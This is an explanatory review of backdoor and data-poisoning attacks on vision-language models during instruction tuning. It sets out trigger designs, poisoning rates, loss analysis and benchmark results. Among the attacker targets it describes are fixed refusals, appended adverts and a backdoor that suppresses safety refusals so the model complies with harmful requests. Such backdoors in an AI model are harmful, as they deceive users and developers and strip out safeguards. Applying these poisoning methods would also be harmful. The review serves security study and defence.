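# Image and text triggers that plant backdoors in vision-language models during instruction tuning

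## How instruction tuning works and where a backdoor enters

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. Such models caption photographs, answer questions about medical scans and describe road scenes for driving systems. Developers usually build one by joining two existing models, one trained on images and one on text, and then training the combination further on examples of the behaviour they want. This last step is called instruction tuning, and each example contains an image, an instruction and a response that follows the instruction.

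A backdoor is an association that an attacker plants during this kind of training. The model behaves normally until a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input, and then it gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance, called the target output. The trigger can be a patch or texture in the image (an image trigger), a phrase in the instruction (a text trigger) or both (a combined trigger). Data poisoning is the broader practice of corrupting training examples, and it can also make a model misbehave on inputs that contain no trigger. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) distinguishes the two, though usage in the field is loose.

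Backdoor attacks are older than instruction-tuned vision-language models. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VL-Trojan*, trace them to BadNets, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg about image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. The trigger was a small patch on the picture. In 2022 Walmer and colleagues extended the attack to visual question answering, where a system answers questions about a picture. Their "dual-key" backdoor activated only when one part of the trigger was in the image and the other was in the question. *VL-Trojan* moved the attack to instruction tuning, and Liang and colleagues present it as the first work to do so for models that write their answers word by word.

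### One image and one question, from input to answer

A typical vision-language model has three parts. The vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors (lists of numbers). The connector, a comparatively small component, converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. The language model then writes the answer.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in much of the backdoor research, has the simplest layout. Its encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder takes an image at 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 squares, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 576 squares. The connector, a two-layer network, then converts each vector to 5,120 numbers, the length of the language model's word vectors in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The first LLaVA's connector had one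 layer, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, found that adding a second improved the model.

Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table maps each token to an embedding, a vector that represents it inside the model. For an eight-token question, the language model receives a sequence of 584 vectors, 576 from the photo and eight from the question. From these it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it produces a stop marker.

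Other models connect the image encoder to the language model differently. In BLIP-2 the connector is a Q-Former, a small network with 32 learned query vectors that extract information from the encoder's output. It takes in 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers and produces 32 vectors of 768, roughly a tenth as many numbers (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023, *BLIP-2*). A linear projection then matches their length to the language model's embeddings, and they go in front of the text. An image trigger can affect the answer only if it survives this compression. OpenFlamingo, an open copy of DeepMind's Flamingo, keeps image vectors out of the text sequence. Its connector consists of a perceiver resampler, which condenses the encoder's output, and cross-attention layers inserted into the language model, through which each text position draws on the image vectors. The smallest OpenFlamingo has such a layer at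 every level of the language model and the largest at every fourth.

### Which parts change during training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers often freeze some parts of the model, leaving their parameters unchanged while the others are trained. This saves computing time and preserves what the frozen parts have already learned. It also means that a backdoor planted during this training can only be stored in the parts that are not frozen.

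| Model | Connector | Trained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | Perceiver resampler and cross-attention layers | Connector | Vision encoder, language model |
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former and linear projection | Connector | Vision encoder, language model |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Two-layer projection | Connector first, then connector and language model | Vision encoder |

*OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) describes this split for the model's original training on web data, except that most versions also learn a few marker embeddings. Liang and colleagues keep the same split when they instruction-tune OpenFlamingo. BLIP-2's row matches the summary in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a recent overview. Only 108 million of the 12.1 billion parameters in the largest version of BLIP-2 are trainable. The row holds only for BLIP-2's general training. When Li and colleagues later tuned the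 model for captioning and question answering, they unfroze the image encoder but kept the language model frozen.

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images, and then the connector and language model together, on 158,000 instruction triplets. The encoder stayed frozen throughout. In *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) describe freezing the encoder as current practice, and criticize the practice for leaving the encoder without safety training.

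In a model tuned the usual way, a backdoor must be in the connector or the language model, because the encoder produces the same vectors for a given picture as it did before tuning, whether or not the picture contains a trigger.

### The loss, with clean and altered examples

The loss is the quantity that training pushes down. Write $I$ for the image, $x$ for the instruction and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the tokens of the response. The model assigns the whole response a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

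$$p(y \mid I, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I, x)$$

Instruction tuning minimizes the average negative logarithm of that probability over the dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(I,x,y) \in D} -\log p(y \mid I, x)$$

The training loss covers only the response tokens and the marker that ends the response. The model receives the image and the instruction as input but isn't trained to predict them.

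An attacker takes some clean triplets and alters them. The image gets an image trigger, or the instruction gets a text trigger, or both, and the target output replaces the response. The poisoned dataset is the union $D = D_c \cup D_p$ of the remaining clean triplets and the altered ones. Nothing else about the training changes. If $\rho$ is the poisoning rate, the share of triplets that the attacker has altered, the same loss splits into two terms:

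$$\mathcal{L}(D_c \cup D_p) = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}(D_c) + \rho\,\mathcal{L}(D_p)$$

Altered triplets could plausibly get into a dataset. Good triplets take a lot of work to write, so, as Liang and colleagues point out, developers turn to outside datasets or have a commercial model generate them. Liu and colleagues, for example, had a text-only version of GPT-4 write the questions and answers from captions and object coordinates, without the pictures.

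In one case, Liang and colleagues altered 116 triplets in a captioning set, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which implies a set of about 23,200. The target output was a sentence stating that the image shows a banana. They trained on each triplet three times, in batches of 16, so only about one batch in thirteen contained an altered triplet.

For one of those triplets, a street scene with the trigger in place, the model might at first give the token "banana" a probability of one in ten thousand at the relevant point in the sentence. That token then adds $-\ln(0.0001) \approx 9.2$ to the triplet's loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.99, it adds only 0.01. The model can learn this association even when such terms have a weight of only 0.5%, because no clean triplet carries the trigger, so the clean examples don't count against the association unless it also affects the model's answers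 on ordinary pictures. This requires the parts being trained to receive different inputs for triggered and clean pictures. If a frozen encoder gives the two nearly identical vectors, lowering the loss on poisoned triplets tends to raise it on clean ones.

The same 116 triplets made up only 0.16% of a second, larger dataset that Liang and colleagues used, where the task was to spot the difference between two images. Readers therefore need both the poisoning rate and the dataset size to work out how many examples an attacker had to insert.

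### What the attacker can make the model answer

A classifier can only be pushed towards a wrong label. A model that writes free text gives an attacker more to choose from, and *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that runs twelve attack methods under common conditions, sorts the choices into five kinds:

- A fixed refusal. The model turns down every triggered request with the same sentence, which amounts to a denial of service.
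- Appended text. The model answers properly and then adds something of the attacker's, such as an advertisement.
- A swapped concept. The model names one thing as another while the sentence around the name stays fluent.
- An answer about another image. Whatever picture the user supplies, the model describes one that the attacker selected.
- A dropped safety refusal. The model complies with harmful requests that it would otherwise decline.

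The banana attack is hard to classify. *BackdoorVLM* lists *VL-Trojan* under swapped concepts, but in captioning the banana sentence replaces the entire caption, which is close to describing another image. When Liang and colleagues lengthened the target phrase from one word to six, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack tended to work less often.

### Measuring whether it worked

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output. The criterion for success depends on the target. For the banana target, Liang and colleagues count wrong captions that mention a banana. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the target output.

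Clean performance is the quality of the model's answers on ordinary inputs, and it has two standard measures. CIDEr, used for captions, compares the word sequences in a generated caption with those in captions people wrote for the same image. It gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset, and scores can exceed 100. The VQA score, used for visual question answering, is based on exact matches between the model's answer and a set of human answers.

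A backdoor needs a high success rate, a low false activation rate and good output quality. If the attacker's target answer were "a banana", a model that gave that answer to everything would have a perfect success rate, but its false activation rate would also be 100% and its first user would notice. A model could also have a perfect success rate and no false activations but write such poor captions that nobody would deploy it.

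Each rate also has to be compared with the unaltered model's rate, since a model may fail to refuse harmful requests even without a backdoor. In *BackdoorVLM*, the unaltered 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 failed to refuse 35.6% of harmful test requests, and Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model of the same size, failed to refuse 7.5%. A triggered success rate of 40% on that LLaVA model would therefore be weak evidence of a backdoor.

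Clean scores are even easier to misread. *BackdoorVLM* uses the untuned model as its clean baseline. After tuning on data with about 1% of examples altered, LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr score rose from 106.1 to roughly 126, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 37.6 to about 137. These gains came from the tuning rather than the backdoor. The tuning data included captions from COCO, the source of the test images, and the models most likely picked up its style. CIDEr also varies with response format, as the paper notes. VQA scores fell by about 1.5 points, but that drop combines the effects of the backdoor and the tuning. Liang and colleagues make a better comparison, with a baseline tuned on the same data without the alterations. It scored 87.17 on COCO captions, and their backdoored model scored 87.19.

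### Two attackers whose numbers do not compare

Published attacks assume one of two very different kinds of attacker. The data-only attacker can add or alter training examples, but someone else runs the training with the ordinary loss. Data-only attackers differ in what they know about the victim model. In *VL-Trojan*, a data-only attack, Liang and colleagues mostly assume the attacker has a copy of the victim's vision encoder, which is plausible because many models use a public version of CLIP. They also test an attacker who has to use a substitute encoder.

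The training attacker runs the training, so they can change the loss function or unfreeze any part of the model before releasing it for others to download. TrojVLM and VLOOD use custom loss functions to train models to insert the attacker's text into otherwise normal answers. BadVision attacks the vision encoder. Jain and colleagues stress that this approach can reach many models, since other developers may build the same encoder into theirs without using the attacker's data.

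*BackdoorVLM* describes both attackers with one formula, the loss on clean examples plus a weight $\lambda$ times the loss on altered ones. For the data-only attacker, it sets $\lambda = 1$ and uses the same loss function for both terms. If the formula were taken literally as a sum of two averages, 116 altered triplets would have as much total weight as the 23,000 clean ones. In practice, training under a data-only attack minimizes the pooled average above, where altered examples carry only their share $\rho$ of the weight, so the formula is best read as shorthand for that average.

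A training attacker controls the loss and does not face this limit. With a poisoning rate of 0.5% and a weight of 200 on each altered example, the two halves of the loss would be about equal, so the poisoning rate would be almost useless as a measure of how hard the training pushed. A 99% success rate at that poisoning rate would be unremarkable for this attacker but alarming for one who could only alter the data. The defences also differ, because a developer can screen a dataset before tuning on it, while someone who downloads a finished model can usually inspect only the model.

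*BackdoorVLM* describes the settings in earlier work as "highly heterogeneous, and often incomparable". Its own experiments still have some of this problem, because its main comparison of data-only attacks uses a poisoning rate of about 1%, while its comparison of training strategies, which includes BadVision, uses 5%.

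## Why a frozen vision encoder makes image triggers hard to learn

The classic image trigger, a small patch pasted onto the picture, works poorly when the vision encoder is frozen. Liang and colleagues tested it on OpenFlamingo as a baseline for their own attack. With 116 altered triplets, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the patch produced the banana caption on 37.3% of triggered COCO images and 52.8% of those from Flickr-30K, another set of captioned photographs. With half as many altered triplets, the rates fell to 0.66% and 0.10%. Liang and colleagues attribute the patch's poor performance to the frozen encoder.

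### Two answers for almost the same input

The encoder turns a street photo $I$ and a copy $I'$ with the patch in one corner into two lists of vectors, $v$ and $v'$. OpenFlamingo's encoder is also a version of CLIP, and a small square in the corner would rarely change the caption that CLIP matches to the photo. So $v'$ is very close to $v$. Tuning could make the two lists more different if it could change the encoder, but a frozen encoder produces the same nearly equal lists throughout training.

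Only the connector can change when Liang and colleagues tune OpenFlamingo. Call its parameters $\psi$. Tuning has to raise two probabilities at once, where $y$ is the normal caption and $\hat{y}$ the target output:

$$p_\psi(y \mid v, x) \quad \text{and} \quad p_\psi(\hat{y} \mid v', x)$$

A change in $\psi$ that makes the banana sentence more likely for $v'$ also makes it more likely for $v$, because the connector receives almost the same input in both cases. Training on the clean examples then moves $\psi$ back.

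The extreme case, where $v'$ equals $v$ exactly, is easy to solve. The model must then give the target output the same probability $p$ with and without the trigger. If the only choice is between the target output and the normal answer, the average loss is

$$-\rho \ln p - (1-\rho)\ln(1-p)$$

and it is lowest at $p = \rho$. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the best the model can do is to give the banana sentence a probability of 0.5%, so a system that always picks the likeliest answer never writes it. More training wouldn't help.

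In practice the two lists always differ a little, so the argument depends on how close they are. Liang and colleagues support it with two plots. The embeddings of clean and triggered images form two separate clusters with a trainable encoder, but overlap heavily with a frozen encoder and a conventional trigger. The plots are weak evidence by themselves because they don't include measured distances, and a two-dimensional plot of vectors with hundreds of dimensions can hide a separation in some other direction.

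Stronger evidence that embedding distance matters comes from changing the trigger while keeping the encoder frozen. When Liang and colleagues optimized the patch to push the embedding away from that of the clean image, the success rate on COCO at a poisoning rate of 0.25% rose from 0.66% to 88.96%. A model with a frozen encoder can therefore learn an image trigger if the trigger moves the encoder's output far enough.

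They also found that conventional triggers worked less often as the number of clean worked examples before the test question increased, up to four. They attribute this to the same overlap, though any weakly learned association might fade this way.

### An illustration: how distance and poisoning rate combine

A simplified model shows why a small distance slows learning so much. It is an illustration and comes from none of the papers. Suppose the encoder turns each picture into a single vector $\phi$, and the trigger adds the same vector $\delta$ to every picture. The length of $\delta$, written $d$, is the distance the trigger moves the embedding. The only trainable part is a linear readout, which computes a score

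$$s = b + w \cdot \phi$$

where $s$ is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the target output instead of its usual answer. The derivation needs four assumptions:

- $b$ stays fixed at a very negative value, so the target output starts with a tiny probability $p_0$.
- $w$ starts at zero.
- The vectors of clean pictures average to zero, and the attacker chooses at random which pictures to alter.
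- Training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$.

The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ has one part from the altered examples and one from the clean ones:

$$-\rho\,(1-p_0)\,\mathbb{E}[\phi + \delta] \;+\; (1-\rho)\,p_0\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

Since $\phi$ averages to zero in both groups, only $-\rho(1-p_0)\delta$ remains. After one step, $w$ is approximately $\eta\rho\delta$. The learned shift is the difference between the scores of a picture with and without the trigger, which is $w \cdot \delta$. After $k$ steps, while the probability of the target output is still low, it is about

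$$k\,\eta\,\rho\,d^2$$

A trigger that moves the embedding only slightly has a weak effect for two reasons. The gradient in the direction of that shift is small, so training learns only a small weight there. The readout then multiplies that weight by the same small shift.

With $k\eta = 1000$, $\rho = 0.5\%$ and $p_0 = 0.01\%$, a trigger that moves the embedding by a distance of 1 produces a shift of 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises the probability of the target output on an average picture to about 1.5%. A trigger that moves the embedding by 0.2 produces a shift of only 0.2, which raises the probability from 0.0100% to 0.0122%. To match the stronger trigger, the attacker would need 25 times the poisoning rate, or 12.5%, or 25 times as much training.

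The product $k\rho$ equals the number of altered examples times the number of passes through the data, divided by the batch size. In this early phase, then, the number of altered examples matters more than their share, and adding clean data doesn't dilute the backdoor as long as the number of passes, the batch size and the learning rate stay the same.

Real training differs from this simplified account in several ways. Connectors aren't linear. Liang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient, so learning speed depends less on both $\rho$ and $d$. A patch also won't add the same vector to every picture, especially if its position varies, so the consistent part of the shift is smaller than $d$. Later in training, the clean examples start to counteract the trigger, and the outcome depends on how much ordinary pictures vary in the direction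 of $\delta$. If they hardly vary, the readout can eventually learn even a tiny shift. So the formula describes how fast a trigger can be learned, but gives little information about whether it can be learned at all.

### The same patch at 1% and at 5%

*BackdoorVLM* is a useful test because it varies the poisoning rate for one trigger while the encoder stays frozen. Its two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, train on 20,000 clean examples drawn from COCO captions, question-answer pairs about pictures, and dialogues from the original LLaVA data. Adding about 200 altered examples gives a poisoning rate of roughly 1%, and adding 1,000 gives roughly 5%. By default, tuning updates the language model and the projection layer, and for LLaVA it makes two passes through the data.

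The patch is a 30-by-30-pixel square of random noise at a random position. On a picture already resized to LLaVA's 336 by 336 pixels, it would cover less than 1% of the area and touch between 9 and 16 of the 576 squares the encoder processes.

The benchmark has strict success criteria. A fixed refusal has to match the attacker's sentence exactly, and appended text has to come at the end of the reply. When the attack suppresses a safety refusal, the reply has to open with a set phrase of compliance. When the attack swaps concepts, the model has to call a car a banana, and when it makes the model answer about a different image, the model has to describe the Mona Lisa.

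The table gives the results for the patch on LLaVA-1.5. Each cell shows the false activation rate, then the attack success rate.

| Target output | 1% poisoning | 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 99.0% |
| Appended text | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 98.3% |
| Dropped safety refusal | 26.1% / 32.3% | 0.3% / 99.7% |
| Swapped concept | 11.2% / 17.1% | 0.1% / 71.7% |
| Answer about another image | 0.2% / 0.6% | 0.3% / 65.4% |

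The encoder was frozen in both columns, so freezing can't be why the attack failed at 1%. With 800 more altered examples, the model went from never giving the fixed refusal to almost always giving it. The patch worked only slightly better on Qwen2.5-VL at 1%, succeeding 5.2% of the time on fixed refusals and 0.0% on appended text. Some triggers worked without the extra examples. A cartoon picture blended faintly over the whole image succeeded 97.3% of the time on LLaVA's fixed refusals at 1%.

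The middle rows at 1% look a lot like the conflict that Liang and colleagues describe. For the dropped refusal, the benchmark's training data also includes refused harmful requests without the trigger, and for the swapped concept, it includes correctly labeled pictures of cars without the trigger. If the model can't distinguish a triggered car from an ordinary one, the simple case above predicts that it will call some of each bananas, in proportion to the share of altered examples among car pictures, which is much larger than 1%.

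The untuned LLaVA-1.5 never called cars bananas, but after tuning it did so on 11.2% of inputs without the patch and 17.1% of inputs with it. At the same poisoning rate, a single trigger word in the instruction gave a 73.0% success rate and no false activations, so the confusion came from using the patch as the trigger, not from the altered examples in general. At a 5% poisoning rate, false activations almost disappeared with the patch as well.

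The fixed refusal shows no such confusion at 1% because it competes with all the responses in the clean dataset. A model that can't detect the patch would give the refusal a probability of about 1%, which is too low for it to appear.

More training also helps the attacker, as the formula predicts. When *BackdoorVLM* extended tuning to as many as five passes at 1%, the patch's success rate rose quickly over the first few passes. Most of the improvement was in targets that amount to fixed text, while targets that depend on what the picture shows remained unreliable.

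The formula also puts the patch results from the two papers in the right order. It multiplies the number of altered examples by the number of passes and the learning rate, then divides by the batch size. In arbitrary units, it gives 6 for the benchmark's fixed-refusal run at 1%, 11 and 22 for the banana runs by Liang and colleagues at 0.25% and 0.5%, and 31 for the benchmark's run at 5%. The success rates were 0%, 0.66%, 37.3% and 99.0%, respectively. The match may be luck, since the models, targets and trainable parts differed, but it offers one explanation for why a patch that failed completely at 1% in one paper partly worked at 0.5% in the other.

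### Training different parts of the model

*BackdoorVLM* also varies which parts of the model change during tuning, using the same patch and a 5% poisoning rate. Judging by the clean scores, the model was LLaVA-1.5. Some runs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The table shows attack success rates.

| Trained parts | Fixed refusal | Appended text | Dropped safety refusal | Swapped concept | Answer about another image |
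|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model only | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and projection | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| Everything | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |
| Language model and projection, LoRA | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| Everything, LoRA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 21.1% | 99.9% |

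Small gaps in this table don't mean much. The third row has the same nominal set-up as the 5% column of the previous table, yet its results differ by up to seven points (64.8% against 71.7% for the swapped concept).

For the fixed refusal, every choice of trainable parts gives at least 99.3%. The most informative row is the one where only the language model is trained. The frozen encoder and projection layer process the patch exactly as they did before tuning, but the trace it leaves in the encoder's output is enough for the language model to learn to respond to it from 1,000 examples.

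Making the model describe the Mona Lisa is harder, and training the encoder seems to help. Training everything gives 98.4%, training the encoder alone gives 85.6%, and training with the encoder frozen gives 59.5%. This fits the idea that a frozen encoder makes image triggers hard to learn, since a trainable encoder can learn to turn any triggered picture into something like the embedding of the target image. But LoRA reaches 93.6% with the encoder frozen, so training the same parts differently closes most of the gap. The paper notes that the different strategies need more customized training settings, and some of the differences in results may come from settings that suited one strategy better than another.

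The swapped concept shows the opposite pattern. Training only the encoder gives the lowest result among the full-parameter runs, 41.4%. The benchmark's explanation is that fine-grained changes of meaning are hard to make through the encoder alone. Training everything with LoRA did worse, producing the swap on 21.1% of triggered inputs and 12.8% of clean ones. Even with a trainable encoder, that model had barely learned to tell triggered inputs from clean ones.

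The results suggest that a small patch needs more altered examples when the encoder is frozen, but that the model can still learn it. How many more is unknown. The comparison of which parts were trained was run only at 5%, where most targets are already near their ceiling. A more informative test would use the same patch at 1% with the encoder unfrozen. Liang and colleagues show the trainable encoder only in their plot of embeddings, without a success rate. Without that test, part of the difficulty at 1% could come from having few examples and little training, which would slow learning with any encoder.

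### Which models and recipes still freeze the encoder

Most published attacks assume a frozen encoder. Of the ten attacks *BackdoorVLM* lists, eight train only the connector, or the connector and the language model. Even attackers who control the training often keep the encoder frozen. For example, *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024), which introduced VLOOD, trains only BLIP-2's Q-Former.

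Developers of open models differ on whether to freeze the vision encoder during instruction tuning. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoVFT*, list LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP as freezing it, and InternVL and Qwen-VL as training it with the rest of the model. But not every Qwen model trains the encoder. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), that model's encoder stayed frozen during both supervised fine-tuning and later training on human preferences.

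The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of pre-training. The first trains only the connector, and the other three train every part of the model, on about 2.1 trillion tokens in total. Altered examples in the data for those three stages could therefore affect the encoder, though planting them there is a different attack from poisoning an instruction-tuning set. The report's description of the instruction tuning that follows doesn't specify whether the encoder is frozen.

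Many instruction-tuning datasets come from people who take a finished open model and adapt it to their own task, and here freezing is still common. The recipes differ in how much else they freeze:

- Language model and connector trained. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) tunes Qwen3-VL-8B this way on about 350,000 examples of operating computer interfaces. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (2026) does the same with the Qwen team's own fine-tuning code.
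- Only the language model trained, through LoRA. *Read Before You Use* (2026) and *RefCaptioner* (2026) both adapt Qwen3-VL in this way and freeze the connector along with the encoder.
- Only the connector trained. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) joins one frozen encoder to frozen language models of up to 743 billion parameters, through a projector of about 50 million.

These papers freeze the encoder for practical reasons. *T2T Technical Report* explains that its screenshots range from 720p to 4K, and that tuning the encoder across such different resolutions would make the gradients noisier. In *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models*, unfreezing the encoder brought no meaningful improvement. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that freezing the encoder while tuning Qwen2.5-VL gave consistently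 better results.

Other recipes do train the vision encoder. *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025), which uses the LLaMA-Factory toolkit, unfreezes the encoder for Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 but keeps it frozen for LLaVA-1.6. *OliveGemma* (2026), a food-recognition model built on PaliGemma 2, freezes the encoder for the first 1,500 steps and then trains it at a tenth of the main learning rate.

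The debate over freezing the encoder is about accuracy, and the designers of these recipes don't seem to have considered backdoors. Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of training the encoder on a LLaVA-style model, using twelve benchmarks, and found that none of the existing methods consistently beat freezing. They explain that different instructions require the encoder to change in different ways. Locating an object requires fine detail, for example, while captioning requires the overall scene. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 68.63% with the encoder frozen throughout and 68.22% with it frozen in only one of three stages.

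The case for unfreezing the encoder is strongest for tasks that depend on small details. *FineViT* (2026) reports the largest gains on tasks such as reading charts and locating objects, and finds a frozen encoder sufficient for general ones. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) found that training the encoder greatly improved a model that produces embeddings for search and comparison, though such a model doesn't write replies. Zhou and colleagues also propose a method that adjusts the encoder according to the instruction, and a 7-billion-parameter model using it outperformed a 13-billion-parameter one on average.

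Freezing the vision encoder gives a developer little protection. The 1,000 altered examples that made the patch work in *BackdoorVLM* would be under 0.3% of a dataset the size of T2T's. It is unknown whether they would still be enough there, because *BackdoorVLM* always used about 20,000 clean examples, but the illustration above suggests that the extra clean data might not do much to protect the model. A developer who unfreezes the encoder so the model reads charts better may make a small patch easier to learn.

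## Triggers borrowed from image classifiers

The small patch is the oldest of the image triggers that researchers designed for classifiers and later tried on vision-language models. Most of the newer ones change the picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. A classifier could usually learn them anyway, because the poisoned training also changed the layers that process the image. A frozen encoder can't adapt this way, and the subtler triggers have mostly done worse on vision-language models.

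### How each design changes the picture

**BadNets** overwrites part of the picture. If $I$ is the clean picture, $\tau$ the trigger, and $m$ a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the altered picture is

$$I' = (1-m)\odot I + m\odot\tau$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Papers that test "BadNets" don't all use the same trigger. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) gives a white square in a fixed corner as the typical case, while *BackdoorVLM* puts a square of noise in a random position.

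**Blended**, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017, mixes a second picture into the whole of the first:

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha\,\tau$$

The share $\alpha$ is typically 0.2, according to *BadCLIP++* (2026), a paper on backdoors in CLIP-style models. No pixel changes by more than 51 levels at that setting, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

**SIG** adds stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave across the picture. The original 2019 attack altered only training pictures that already belonged to the target class and kept their labels, so someone checking the labels would have found nothing wrong.

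**FTrojan** and **LowFrequency** represent an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. The attacker changes the strength of a few waves and converts the result back into pixels, which spreads a small change over many pixels. LowFrequency came out of work showing that many triggers leave telltale traces in the fine waves, so it changes only the coarse ones.

**ISSBA** uses a neural network to hide a short message in each picture. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the result as an instance-specific trigger, meaning that the pixel changes differ from picture to picture even though the message stays the same.

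**WaNet** warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, using what *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls a smooth spatial deformation field.

**InputAware** trains a second network, a generator, to produce a different pattern for every picture.

Attackers could plant BadNets, Blended, SIG, FTrojan, LowFrequency and ISSBA by altering only the training data, although ISSBA also required them to train the hiding network beforehand. WaNet and InputAware assumed that the attacker ran the training. In WaNet, the attacker also trained the classifier on correctly labeled pictures with other, random distortions, so that it would respond only to the chosen distortion. In InputAware, the attacker trained the generator and the classifier together, and a pattern made for one picture wasn't supposed to work on another. An attacker who can only alter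 data can copy the look of WaNet and InputAware triggers, but not the training that made classifiers respond to them.

All eight also relied on a classifier whose image features could change during training. A network trained to separate warped traffic signs from straight ones can learn to detect the warp. CLIP's training did not reward this, because the captions it learned from rarely depend on whether a photo is slightly bent.

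### Three tests with different set-ups

Three papers have tested several of these triggers against instruction-tuned models: *VL-Trojan* and *BackdoorVLM*, both discussed earlier, and *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *VL-Trojan*. Most of the third paper concerns users whose images differ from the attacker's, but it starts with a test in which the two sets of images are alike.

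| | *VL-Trojan* | *BackdoorVLM* | *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenFlamingo | LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OpenFlamingo |
| Trained parts | Connector | Language model and connector | Connector |
| Poisoning rate | 0.5% and 0.16% | About 1% and 5% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Target output | Caption naming a banana | Five kinds | Caption naming a banana |

All three kept the vision encoder frozen.

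*VL-Trojan* had the smallest budget, 116 altered examples. In the main test, OpenFlamingo was tuned and tested on captioning. In the cross-task test, the model was tuned to describe the difference between two images. The attacker put the trigger in one image of each altered pair and added a response saying that this image showed a banana and the other didn't. The model was then tested on captioning single images, which the altered examples never included. The table gives attack success rates.

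| Trigger | Captions, COCO | Captions, Flickr-30K | Cross-task, COCO | Cross-task, Flickr-30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 37.30% | 52.80% | 26.80% | 35.90% |
| Blended | 30.72% | 24.50% | 37.18% | 32.00% |
| ISSBA | 10.36% | 12.10% | 2.08% | 2.10% |
| FTrojan | 0.78% | 0.10% | 1.42% | 1.20% |
| SIG | 0.88% | 0.20% | 2.32% | 3.40% |

The two visible triggers did best. On COCO, the patch led in the captioning test and the Blended overlay led in the cross-task test. Although the cross-task dataset was about three times as large, Blended worked better there than in captioning, and the patch lost only about a quarter of its success. This fits the earlier point that the number of altered examples matters more than their share. Liang and colleagues conclude that using the model for a task it wasn't tuned on doesn't reliably protect a user.

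The lowest rates may only reflect how often a clean model wrongly mentions a banana, which the paper doesn't report. Caption quality on clean images doesn't indicate which attacks worked. CIDEr scores on COCO for these five attacks ranged from 86.05 to 89.89, a range that includes the unattacked model's score.

How well an image trigger works depends on more than the encoder. Liang and colleagues tested attacks on OpenFlamingo models of different sizes, all with the same frozen encoder. In most cases, attacks worked more often on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 3-billion one, whose language model has the same design but is smaller. The patch, however, worked better on the 4-billion model, which uses a different language model, than on the 9-billion one.

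The 37.3% figure for the patch may also depend on the tests used. The 2024 preprint claimed a lead of 62.52 points over the baselines, the gap between the new attack's 99.82% and the patch's 37.30%. The abstract of the 2025 journal version gives the lead as 15.68 points. The most likely reason is that the strongest baseline did much better in the newer tests.

The previous section gave *BackdoorVLM*'s attack success rates for the patch on LLaVA. The next table adds its rates for the other triggers and for the patch on Qwen2.5-VL.

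| Trigger, model and poisoning rate | Fixed refusal | Appended text | Dropped safety refusal | Swapped concept | Answer about another image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended, LLaVA, 1% | 97.3% | 93.5% | 95.4% | 70.2% | 93.8% |
| Blended, Qwen, 1% | 64.3% | 29.9% | 69.0% | 36.3% | 72.2% |
| SIG, LLaVA, 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.0% | 25.1% | 8.6% |
| SIG, Qwen, 1% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 23.4% | 4.5% |
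| Patch, Qwen, 1% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 37.2% | 19.9% | 3.0% |
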